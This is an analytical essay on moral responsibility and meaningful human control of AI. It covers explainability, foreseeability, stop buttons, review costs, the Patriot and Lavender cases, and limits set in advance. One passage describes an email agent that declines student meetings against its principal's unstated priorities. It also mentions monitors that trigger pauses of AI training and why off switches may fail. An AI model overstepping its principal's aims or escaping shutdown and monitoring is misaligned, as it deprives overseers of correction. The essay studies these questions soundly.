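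Kozlovski discusses several possible responses without settling on one. Designers could pick one precise definition of the disputed standard and apply it consistently, although the choice would be arbitrary. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that when options are "on a par", a person can commit herself to one and so give herself a reason to choose it, but it is hard to see how a machine could do this for her. Others would have AI systems make no recommendation in such cases. This would leave the choice to a person, but it might make the systems much less useful if such cases are common.

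The problem affects tracing too, at least for systems that advise people. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, a personnel executive who rejects an applicant, April, because a program recommended it. Herbert doesn't know that the program is biased against Black women. He can explain why he trusted an accredited program, but not why it recommended rejecting her. Explanations are often used to fill this gap, and one that listed the reasons for the recommendation might have exposed the bias.

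A list of reasons is less helpful when the reasons don't settle the choice. Suppose a program recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another and cites the first patient's age. A doctor can check that age is a legitimate consideration, which may be enough to rule out a plainly bad reason. But the second patient may be healthier or have more dependent children. If her family asks why she did not get the organ, the doctor cannot justify the decision by citing only the other patient's age.

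To answer the family, the doctor would need to know how the program weighed these considerations and which weights its designers chose. Kozlovski adds that the doctor may hesitate to challenge a reasonable recommendation, even though the opposite one would also have been reasonable. She would then approve a choice between two patients without having made it herself.

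## Does responsibility require understanding the system's reasoning, or only foreseeing what it may do?

A person can be to blame for harm a machine causes even if she does not know why the machine acted as it did. It is usually enough that she could have foreseen harm of that kind and had no good reason to risk it. But some wrongs depend on the reasons for a decision as well as its effects, and the people harmed may want more than someone to blame.

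### The knowledge condition

Philosophers widely accept that a person is responsible for an action only if she knew, or could have known, what she was doing. This is called the knowledge condition, or epistemic condition. *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a woman who turns on a light and, through a freak combination of circumstances, electrocutes her neighbour. Her single action can be described as flicking a switch, turning on a light, or electrocuting a neighbour. She is responsible for it under the first two descriptions but not the third, because she was in no position to know that the third applied.

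As with the tracing condition, culpable ignorance is no excuse. If an electrician had written to warn the woman about the wiring and she had thrown the letter away, she would be indirectly responsible for the death.

Baum and colleagues apply this to Herbert, who rejected April on the advice of a biased but accredited hiring program. He isn't at fault for not knowing about the bias, so they conclude that he is responsible for rejecting her but not for discriminating against her.

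This example favours the view that people need to know a system's reasons, because whether someone has directly discriminated depends on why they made the decision. One manager might reject April because she lacks a qualification and another because of her race, and the effect on her would be the same. Even if Herbert knew every effect of a particular decision, he could not tell from them which manager he resembled. By contrast, when a missile hits a bus, the passengers are dead whatever the computer's reason for choosing the bus, and a commander could have foreseen their deaths without knowing that reason.

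### Negligence, recklessness and "should have known"

The law has its own versions of the knowledge condition. Under the American Model Penal Code, an influential template for state criminal law, a person is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if she should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't. Neither definition requires her to know how the harm would happen. For example, a driver who takes an icy bend too fast can be reckless even if she doesn't understand how ice reduces friction.

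Someone who takes a foreseeable risk is blameworthy only if the risk is also unjustifiable. A surgeon who foresees that one patient in a hundred will die from an operation may still do nothing wrong by performing it. Test results help a commander foresee what her weapon may do, and help others judge whether the risk was justified.

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally responsible for her forces' crimes if she knew or "should have known" that they were committing or about to commit them, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power. She has to know what her soldiers are doing, or what the warning signs are, but she needn't know their motives.

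This rule applies only when the forces have committed a crime, and an autonomous weapon can't commit one. If a commander launches a weapon herself, the attack is her own act, and the court generally requires more than negligence to convict her. To convict her of causing excessive civilian harm, for example, it would have to find that she launched the attack knowing the harm would be clearly excessive. A commander who should have known that her weapon confuses buses with troop carriers, but didn't, might therefore be negligent and still escape conviction for a war crime.

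### How specific does foresight have to be?

Two famous compensation cases show that liability can depend heavily on how the harm is described. In the first, which the Privy Council in London decided in 1961, the crew of the *Wagon Mound* had carelessly let furnace oil leak into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and caused serious damage. Anyone could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, but the trial judge had found that the defendants could not reasonably have known it would burn on water, so they were not liable for the fire.

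In the second case, from 1963, workmen in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy of eight knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held that it didn't matter that the explosion was unforeseeable, because anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp.

Courts ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not whether the exact way it happened was. The result depends on how broadly they define the type.

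Suppose a commander sends out a weapon to attack military lorries on a certain road, and it destroys a bus. Whether she could have foreseen the harm depends on how specifically we describe it. If we describe it as "someone may be hurt", anyone using a weapon could have foreseen it, so careful and careless commanders are equally responsible. Nobody could have foreseen that "this bus will be hit at ten past four", so that description would excuse even a careless commander. The most useful description is in between. For example, she could have known that the weapon sometimes mistakes large civilian vehicles for lorries, and that buses use the road in the afternoon. To foresee this risk, she needed to know the weapon's limits and the local traffic, but not why the weapon selected this bus.

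Sparrow's artillery officer is responsible under this intermediate description of what must be foreseen, because the officer knows that some shells will land off target, though not which ones. Matthias's responsibility gap is easier to argue for if responsibility requires foreseeing the particular event, such as the Mars rover driving into a specific hole.

Baum and colleagues also sometimes rely on a specific description of the harm. They argue that the developers and buyers of an AI system often can't foresee "particular harmful future outputs", and so aren't indirectly responsible for them. Even a thoroughly tested system may fail when features of a situation combine in an unusual way. Testing for bias is also difficult when developers have no data on, say, applicants' sexual orientation. Despite these obstacles, a developer may still be able to predict that the program will wrong someone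 like April, even if not April in particular.

They have a better argument that doesn't depend on the description. Suppose the program is the least biased that anyone could build, and less biased than most managers, but still treats a few applicants unfairly. Its makers can foresee this, but they do nothing wrong by selling it. If April is one of those applicants, she has suffered discrimination and nobody is to blame.

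Baum and colleagues resist that result, though some people would accept it. First, people who expect blame have an incentive to be careful. Second, the victim of a natural disaster can't justly blame anyone, but many people built and used the system that harmed April, so it seems that she should be able to demand an apology from someone. They propose that a person make each decision after seeing the system's reasons. If Herbert learns that the program marked April down for her college, hobbies and postcode, he may notice that the college is historically Black, and he can check how the program rated similar applicants. If he then rejects her without checking, he can be responsible for the discrimination as well as the rejection.

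### The case for relying on tests

Medicine provides the most persuasive examples of responsible decisions made without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. Patients and doctors were right to rely on evidence that these drugs worked.

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London drew on such cases to argue that where people know little about underlying causes, it is a mistake to prefer an explainable program to a more accurate one, because patients will suffer from the missed diagnoses. Explanations can also harm patients by making a bad treatment seem plausible. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because of a theory that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London would instead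 restrict each program to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. In effect, he asks doctors to know a program's effects and limits.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret to more accurate ones they can't. If so, designers have a reason to build interpretable systems, since an accurate program doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it. This is a good point about which systems doctors will use, but it doesn't show that a doctor who relies on a well-tested black box is acting irresponsibly.

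In 2021, Durán and Jongsma took a position they called "computational reliabilism", which is similar to London's. They hold that a doctor is justified in believing a program's output, such as a recommended dose of chemotherapy, if a reliable process produced it. Buijsman points out in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) that they mean more by "reliable" than a high test score. Indicators of reliability include how experts specified, coded and maintained the program, and whether its method makes scientific sense. A program that identified criminals from photographs of their faces would fail this standard even if it tested well, because experts have no reason to think facial structure indicates criminality.

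Meeting that condition can require some knowledge of the system's reasons. Experts can reject the face program because they know it uses only faces. If a program has thousands of facts about each person, experts may need to know which facts it uses before they can judge whether its method makes sense.

Buijsman also distinguishes being justified in believing an output from being justified in acting on it. He interprets the case for reliability as a theory of fair procedure, under which a procedure, usually illustrated by a criminal trial, is just if it reaches the right result often enough. But even if only results matter, the program's accuracy isn't the same as the accuracy of the final decision, because people may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

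### Which decisions need explanations?

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to the idea that AI systems in general should be explainable. He thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. Similarly, it would be odd to require that all children be explicable. He demands to know why his daughter hit her brother, but when she suddenly starts dancing, he doesn't mind that she can't say why.

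Robbins likewise argues that a bank doesn't need to know why a program flagged a card payment as possible fraud, because the customer can confirm the payment. He also gives the example of a program that checks emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and was on average 30 seconds faster. Robbins thinks it can't do harm, since a patient whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without the program. But this assumes that the operators stay as alert as before. An operator who would otherwise have recognised the cardiac arrest might dismiss the signs because the program gave no alert.

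Robbins thinks that when the stakes are high, as in refusing a loan or labeling a prisoner dangerous, the person who controls the decision must be able to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the machine's output, and must know the considerations behind it to do so. A machine's good record isn't enough, just as nobody would accept "she is the best surgeon in the world" as an explanation for why a heart surgeon left a sponge inside a patient.

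Robbins argues that explanations may not make machine learning suitable for decisions that require them. To evaluate an explanation, someone has to know which considerations are acceptable. If people already know that, he says, they can write the considerations into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning. He concludes that decisions requiring explanations should not be left to machine-learning systems.

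This seems too strict. People can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones and say how to weigh them. A radiologist who learns that a program diagnosed a tumour from a label in the corner of the scan knows to disregard the diagnosis, even though she couldn't write a program that finds tumours.

### When a good record is not enough

Tests can show that a system is reliable only if somebody knows the right answers. Baum and colleagues extend Herbert's story to a case where nobody does. He reads the ten best applications himself and puts April in his top three because of her experience, grades and foreign language. The program leaves her out of its top three. It might be biased, or its ranking might reflect the fact that people with her qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so he can only choose arbitrarily between its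 ranking and his own.

Herbert could rely on his own judgment or the program's, whichever has the better record. Baum and colleagues accept that this sometimes works, but the records may be equally good, or they may be unknown, because a company rarely finds out how the people it rejected would have performed. They conclude that an unexplained recommendation is useless when Herbert agrees with it and undermines his responsibility when he doesn't. That goes a little too far, since a disagreement could prompt him to reread April's application. But he would still have to decide without knowing what the recommendation was based on.

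The same problem affects proportionality, the rule that an attack must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Applying this rule is partly a matter of prediction. A program that estimates how many civilians a bomb will kill can be tested against the results of earlier attacks, and a commander could reasonably rely on it without knowing how it reached its estimate.

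The rest of the judgement is a comparison between lives and military advantage, and there is no set of correct answers to test it against. In its 2003 judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected from the information available. To apply that test, a court has to know what information the commander had and what she made of it. If she accepts a program's output that an attack is "proportionate", with no further detail, she hasn't made the judgement herself, because she doesn't know how much advantage the program assumed or how many deaths it treated as acceptable for that advantage.

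### Reasons in unfamiliar situations

Understanding a system's reasoning can also help people foresee what it will do in untested conditions. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway. People generally discover such mistakes through extensive testing, because they don't understand the system well enough to anticipate them. If engineers had known that the software identified traffic lights mainly by colour and shape, they could have guessed that it would have trouble with the moon and perhaps some shop signs.

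In one well-known case, a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would die rated those with asthma as low-risk. The rating was accurate only because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the program to decide who could go home, it would have denied those patients the treatment that made the predictions true. Someone who knew that the program treated asthma as a good sign could have spotted the danger beforehand.

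London replies that the program was a good predictor of deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different task without testing it on that task. He is right that a trial could have revealed the problem. But someone has to realise that the hospital would be using the program for a different task, and knowing how the program reaches its predictions makes that easier. An accurate explanation of a system's reasoning is therefore useful for safety, even to someone who cares only about the system's effects.

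### Objecting to a decision

The person affected by a decision may need something different from the person in control. Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a right to explanations because they have a right to "informed self-advocacy". As Buijsman describes it, people need to know how a system of rules works so that they can pursue their goals within it, and they need to be able to hold someone to account for past mistakes and unfairness. An applicant who learns that a bank refused her because of an old debt can apply again once she has paid it off, or show that the debt was never hers.

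A published error rate doesn't help her do either. The bank's program may be right about 95 per cent of applicants, but she wants to argue that it is wrong about her. Buijsman accepts that openness about a system's purpose, accuracy and biases lets people object to the system as a whole, but it doesn't let them dispute the reasoning in their own case.

This also shows the limits of London's analogy with drugs. A doctor and patient normally want the same thing, so the patient can accept lithium because it works, but the applicant and the bank may want different things. A program could serve the bank well while wrongly refusing a few good customers, and those customers would have reason to ask for more than proof that it works.

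Robbins would answer that an explanation for the applicant serves a different goal from human control. The loan officer has the expertise to judge whether a debt-to-income ratio justifies a refusal, and the applicant often doesn't. That may be true, but the officer can't tell the applicant anything she can't find out herself.

### Can a commander treat a machine like a soldier?

Commanders have long relied on soldiers whose reasoning they can't observe. A captain who tells a sergeant to hold a crossroads doesn't know how he will decide whether an approaching car is a threat. She knows his training, his record and the orders she gave him. If that is enough for her to send him responsibly, it may seem unfair to require her to know more about a machine with a better record before she sends it.

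The comparison does show that responsibility can't require fully understanding how a subordinate thinks. Asking the sergeant for his reasons only partly helps, because people often make up explanations afterwards without realising it.

But the captain can also draw on what subordinates understand. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* points out that human subordinates absorb an organisation's aims through training and shared experience. A manager can ask one of them, "Do you see why this matters?" and correct a misunderstanding. An AI agent may answer the same question well, but the conversation will not necessarily change how it behaves.

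The greater difference is in who can be held responsible for a wrongful killing. If the sergeant shoots a family in their car, he can be blamed and tried for it. The captain may share the blame if she trained him badly or ignored warnings, but he can be held responsible even if nobody proves that she did. A machine can't be blamed in the sergeant's place because, as Robbins says, only human beings can be held morally accountable. If a machine kills the family, either the people who built, tested and used it are responsible or nobody is.

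This doesn't prove that the captain has to know the machine's reasons. She might instead need to know more about its limits than she would about a soldier's, or use it only where mistakes would do little harm. The law could also make someone pay without finding fault, as it does when a car's registered keeper is liable for damage the car causes. The family would then be compensated but would still have no one to blame.

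### Settling matters before the machine acts

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* tries to keep someone responsible for an AI agent without requiring that person to foresee each of its actions. Its main example is an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. The agent handles dozens of messages an hour, so the leader would gain little from using it if she approved each reply.

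Reviewing the results afterwards may be too late. Suppose the agent declines several meetings in a week, each for a sensible reason, such as a clash with an earlier appointment. Most of the people it turns away are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader thinks supervising students is one of her main duties and would never have approved this pattern, but no single refusal would have revealed it.

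The proposal is that she write down a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It has four parts:

- the purposes of the work, and which ones take priority if they conflict;
- the boundaries of the agent's authority, including the tools, data and people it may deal with;
- the considerations that should guide it when no rule settles a case, such as her duty to her students or the confidentiality of unpublished research;
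- the triggers that make it stop and consult a person, such as uncertainty, an unfamiliar situation, high stakes or a worrying pattern in its past actions.

The boundaries resemble the limits on targets, area and duration that diplomats discussed for weapons. The considerations require more of the leader, because she has to say what she cares about in enough detail for the agent to act on it, and she will probably leave things out. She is therefore supposed to inspect what the agent has done, compare it with the agenda and revise the agenda repeatedly. When she sees how many students the agent has turned away, she may discover a priority she had never thought to write down.

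If the agent does harm anyway, the paper argues that she has "strict moral answerability". People with a stake in the matter, such as the neglected student, can demand that she explain and justify what happened, even if she did nothing wrong and couldn't have foreseen it. She might reply that the agenda was right and the refusals were justified, or that she made an excusable mistake. She becomes open to blame only if she has no adequate answer.

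The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected that people can't be answerable for what they had no opportunity to avoid. The paper uses a reply from one of its authors, Maximilian Kiener, that distinguishes two kinds of opportunity. The leader may have had no chance to stop a particular leak of a confidential manuscript, but she had a chance to take precautions against leaks in general. In effect, Kiener uses the broader description of the harm, which works well here because being answerable for a harm is a lighter burden than being blamed for it.

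The scheme guarantees that someone owes the student an answer, but not a good answer. The paper maintains that the student has a right to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed the considerations. In that case the leader can describe her instructions and apologise, but she can't say why the agent turned the student away.

Partly for this reason, the paper requires more than foresight. The system must also keep enough of the material behind each action for people to work out how that action relates to the agenda, in a form they can realistically read. If a high-risk agent can't meet all of the paper's technical conditions, including this one, the paper concludes that people should postpone using it. The paper also warns that agendas and inspections can become "oversight theatre", in which an organisation fills in the documents without controlling anything.

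### What is the control for?

People who disagree about how much understanding control requires often want control for different reasons. Jovana Davidovic argued in 2023 that debates about meaningful human control commonly fail to identify its purpose, and that institutions should be designed differently depending on that purpose. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), Robbins later analysed the words "meaningful", "human" and "control" separately to show how many things the phrase can cover.

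Liu and Xu define meaningful human control as requiring that humans understand how an AI system makes decisions and have working mechanisms to correct it. They argue that only people who understand the decision process can intervene effectively. This is doubtful as a general claim, since a passenger can stop a train in an emergency without knowing how it works. It is more plausible for a doctor deciding whether to overrule a diagnosis.

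If the purpose is safety, people should prefer whatever arrangement causes the least harm, with or without explanations. Baum and colleagues accept this for self-driving cars. They think it may be right to tolerate a responsibility gap if the cars prove much safer than human drivers and there is no time to explain a situation and hand over control. They don't extend this to autonomous weapons, because they think the stakes are too high.

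If the purpose is to have someone responsible, it matters what "responsible" means. Kozlovski distinguishes accountability, which makes someone a fair target for blame or punishment, from answerability, which means being able to explain and justify a decision, and attributability, which means the decision reflects a person's own values. A commander who ignored test results can be accountable for bombing the wrong building even if she can't explain why the weapon chose it. Herbert isn't responsible for discriminating against April in any of these senses, because he didn't know about the bias and it wasn't his own.

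A separate objection concerns dignity. Some people think it is wrong for a machine to decide that a person should die, however accurate it is, because nobody has recognised the victim as a human being. Explaining how the machine chose its target wouldn't answer this objection, and neither would proving that the commander foresaw the effects, because neither shows that a human considered the decision to kill.

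The strongest argument for requiring reasons is about legitimacy. Buijsman cites Seth Lazar's argument that AI systems give some people power over others, and that this power needs proper authority even when it produces the best results. A benefits office might use a program that makes fewer mistakes than its staff did. Claimants could still object that nobody can tell them why they lost their income, just as they could object to an official who was usually right but refused to give reasons.

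Buijsman suggests that most of these demands can be met without making the machine explainable, as long as people can explain the final decision. An opaque program could, for example, pick out files that deserve a closer look without proposing a decision, and the official could then decide each claim on evidence she can cite to the claimant. A commander could likewise use a program to find vehicles worth examining, then judge from other evidence whether each one was a lawful target. This works only if people have time to reach their own judgement, and the crew of a ship under missile attack does not.

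## When is the power to intervene enough?

The power to stop a system is enough when a person can tell from its behaviour that something is wrong and can stop it in time without causing much harm. Many overseers formally have this power but can't use it in practice. Limits that people set before the system starts are often a better safeguard than a person who is supposed to step in.

### What a successful intervention requires

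Suppose a factory robot is about to injure a worker, and a supervisor reaches for the stop button. She can prevent the injury only if five conditions hold:

- She notices the danger.
- She has time to act.
- She has the authority to stop the machine without asking a manager.
- The robot has a safe state to return to, which here just means standing still.
- Her command takes effect, so the button has to work.

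Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a more general account. They argue that an effective overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She also needs "epistemic access", which means knowing enough about her situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would do. She needs enough self-control to choose an action and carry it out, which she may lose after a sleepless night or hours of watching self-driving cars do nothing unusual. On their account, someone who meets these three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, but to be an effective overseer she must also have fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce it.

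Authority, a safe state and a working command all contribute to causal power. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default. The overseer also needs epistemic access to notice the danger. Time affects both, because a rushed overseer may not work out what is happening, or may do so too late to intervene.

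The five conditions leave out the overseer's state of mind. A personnel manager may have to prevent unfair rejections while inviting only the best candidates to interview, and these duties can conflict. An overseer who has to file a report each time she overrules the machine may let a doubtful output pass because she can't think how to justify her objection.

Most of the conditions require no knowledge of the system's reasons. The supervisor needs to know that the button works, but not how. To judge whether she has enough time, someone has to know how quickly the harm could develop, but that is knowledge of effects rather than reasons.

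Whether a system has a safe state also depends on the effects of stopping it. A robot arm can safely freeze, but an aircraft in flight can't, and a car that halts in the fast lane may cause a crash. People may also come to depend on a system so heavily that switching it off does harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists human dependence, distributed systems and the difficulty of detecting the problem among the reasons why a simple off switch may not be sufficient.

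Noticing a problem is the condition most likely to require knowing the system's reasons. The supervisor doesn't need them to see a hand under the press. A driver who knows that her car's sensors fail in fog can take over when fog appears, before the car has done anything wrong, so she only needs to know the car's limits. But a rejected job application looks the same whether the program rejected it for a good reason or a bad one, so the personnel officer has to learn the reason or assess the applicant herself.

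She may also need to know what information the program received. Sterz and colleagues point out that the list in Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions a system's output but not its input. An officer who knows that the program read only the first page of each CV can correct for this, even if she knows nothing else about how it scores them.

Making the command take effect quickly may be the easiest part of intervening. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Reaching that decision can take much longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that under procedures OpenAI announced in August, automated monitors alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity during training. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm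 is false, they must pause the training run immediately.

Under this rule, people can stop the model without understanding what it was doing, because not understanding it is a reason to stop. This makes sense for a training run, where a pause mostly loses money and time, but it would be a bad rule for an aircraft's flight controls.

### Reviewing 10,000 decisions a day

Stopping good decisions can be a large part of the cost of oversight. The following figures are invented to illustrate this.

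A program makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A reviewer checks every decision before it takes effect. She catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones but also wrongly stops 5 per cent of the good ones, so she blocks 8 harmful decisions and about 500 good ones a day. If she wrongly stopped only 0.5 per cent of the good ones, she would block about 50 of them.

| Each day | 5% wrongful stops | 0.5% wrongful stops |
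|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions blocked | 8 | 8 |
| Harmful decisions missed | 2 | 2 |
| Good decisions blocked | about 500 | about 50 |
| Stops that were justified | about 1 in 63 | about 1 in 7 |

At 20 seconds per decision, the review takes about 56 hours, so the company needs at least seven people working eight-hour shifts without a break. A reviewer who approved every decision without reading it would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, which makes it tempting to stop looking.

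Leaving aside the reviewers' pay, the less accurate review is worthwhile only if a harmful decision does more than about 62 times as much damage as a wrongful stop, and the more accurate review only if it does more than about 6 times as much. If the program approves card payments and a wrongful stop means a customer must confirm a purchase by text message, either review might be worthwhile. If it allocates emergency housing, the less accurate review's 500 wrongful refusals a day might do more damage than the 8 mistakes it prevents.

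Now suppose explanations account for the drop in wrongful stops from 500 to 50, and that reading them adds 10 seconds to each decision. This adds about 28 hours of work a day and prevents about 450 wrongful stops, or one for every 3.7 minutes of extra work. The explanations are worth reading if preventing a wrongful stop is worth more than 3.7 minutes of a reviewer's time, as it would be in almost any decision about someone's home or job.

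Providing explanations only where they are likely to matter may save time. A reviewer could make a quick first check without them. A colleague could then use a full explanation to review each of the roughly 508 decisions the reviewer would stop, spending two minutes on each. This takes about 17 hours instead of 28. If the colleague releases nine-tenths of the good decisions and none of the harmful ones, the result is the same.

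Reviewing the stopped decisions again won't catch the two harmful ones that the first reviewer let through. If those two might kill someone, the company should prioritise catching them over avoiding wrongful stops. Explanations are then worth providing if they help reviewers recognise harmful decisions that look normal. This assumes that explanations make reviewers more accurate, which only experiments can show.

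### The Patriot shootdowns

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Raytheon, which makes the Patriot air defence system, as describing "automated operations" with a human override. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, explains what this meant in practice. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

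Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq War of 2003. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They were authorised to fire in self-defence and followed their rules of engagement.

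The Patriot crew lacked the knowledge to see that the classification was wrong. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a limited view of the aircraft in the area. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms.

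An explanation might have helped. The computer had matched the Tornado's descent and missing transponder reply to criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. If the crew had seen this, they might have realised that a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would look the same. But knowing the system's limits might have been enough. The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

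After this accident, Patriot units put their launchers on standby. They could leave the system in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare to fire. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead.

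The director had the authority to give the order, and it took effect at once. But he either didn't know or had forgotten what it would do. Explaining why the computer had classified what it detected as a missile would not have given him this knowledge of effects.

Hawley believes operators often need "a deep knowledge" of an automated system to intervene properly, including how its algorithms determine what it does. The F-18 case partly supports this. The director needed to understand how the firing modes and launcher settings worked together, but not how the software recognised missiles. The crew that shot down the Tornado might have benefited from knowing how it did so.

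Misidentifications were extremely rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Two mistakes is about one per 20,000 flights, and the rate per observation is lower still, since Patriots may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Yet two of the 11 engagements by American units hit friendly aircraft. As with the reviewer's wrongful stops, when real threats are scarce, even a very low error rate makes mistakes a large share of all engagements.

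The board concluded that operators should have more control over Patriot batteries. The Army now teaches trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that similar incidents still happened in later tests, especially when operators faced situations they had not seen in training. He doubts that anyone can reliably supervise such a system, because people are very bad at staying alert through long periods when nothing happens. American air defences had to be under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term, and he says officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

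### Twenty seconds for each target

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a program that the Israeli military had reportedly used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. The investigation relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. They said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects, and that the army had approved its use after checking a sample and finding it was right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

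The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to check independently that each target is lawful.

These accounts are partly compatible, since the rules could be as the military describes them even if officers under pressure didn't follow them. But the claim about 20 seconds depends on anonymous testimony, and the military's statement doesn't show how long the checks took in practice.

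If the officers are right, the check was close to useless. Confirming that a target was male could catch cases where the program had marked a woman, but not cases where it had marked a man who shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone. If the program wrongly marked one in ten of the 37,000 people, it made 3,700 mistakes. Checking everyone on the list for 20 seconds each would have taken one officer about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

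The officer had the authority to reject a target and could do so before anyone dropped a bomb. But he couldn't notice a mistake, because a name on a list looks the same whether or not it belongs there. To know when to object, he would have needed to see the evidence for the target and have time to assess it. In this case, the power to intervene is of little use to someone who doesn't know why the target was chosen.

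Less is known about the use of AI in the war with Iran in 2026. That March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that American forces were using AI tools to sort through large amounts of data, and said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. His statement doesn't establish how long those people spent on each target, or how much they knew about the reasons for selecting it.

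The New York Times reported the same month that a preliminary American inquiry had blamed outdated target data for a strike on a girls' school in Minab. To correct for this, a reviewer would have needed to know how old the data were. The inquiry's finding isn't evidence that AI chose the school.

### Who takes the blame

When an intervention fails, the person who had the power to intervene is the easiest to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examines several well-known accidents with automated systems and their press coverage, and argues that people may assign responsibility to someone who had little control over what the system did. The name comes from the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system "at the expense of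 the nearest human operator".

The F-18 case fits this description well. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought he had enough evidence to do so and had not. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The British inquiry into the Tornado instead listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the training and the planning of flight routes, and did not single out anyone in the Patriot crew.

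The Uber crash of 2018 is less clear. The test driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors had decided years earlier not to charge the company. But investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Elaine Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, and that the car didn't warn the driver until a fraction of a second before it. The driver deserved some blame, but so did the people who had designed a job that required hours of unbroken attention and a car that didn't alert her when she needed to intervene.

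By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, an overseer isn't responsible for failing to use her stop button if she lacks the time or knowledge to use it. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on oversight and blame, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. These feelings don't prove that the participants were blameless, but they suggest that an overseer with no real choice may stop thinking of the outcome as hers, which is a problem when her job is to prevent accidents.

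### Limits set in advance

The best case for control without comprehension relies on limits set in advance, not on someone stepping in at the last moment. People can decide where a system may operate, for how long, and how many actions it may take, as diplomats in Geneva proposed for autonomous weapons. These limits keep working when the overseer is bored, asleep or out of contact. They also cap the worst plausible outcome, regardless of why the system acts as it does.

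Suppose the program that makes 10,000 decisions a day may refuse at most 200 people before someone has to look at the results. If a fault makes it start refusing everyone at midnight, it will wrongly refuse about 200 people instead of thousands, even though nobody noticed the fault or can explain it. The limit does much less to prevent the 10 harmful decisions on an ordinary day, because they fall well within it.

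Limits also shift responsibility to someone with more time to decide. A commander who sets an area and a duration can first study the test results and ask for advice. If she gets it wrong, blaming her is fairer than blaming an operator who had a minute to choose.

The Patriot inquiries support this approach. The British board thought the criteria for classifying missiles should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. Either measure might have saved the Tornado, even if the Patriot crew had understood the software no better.

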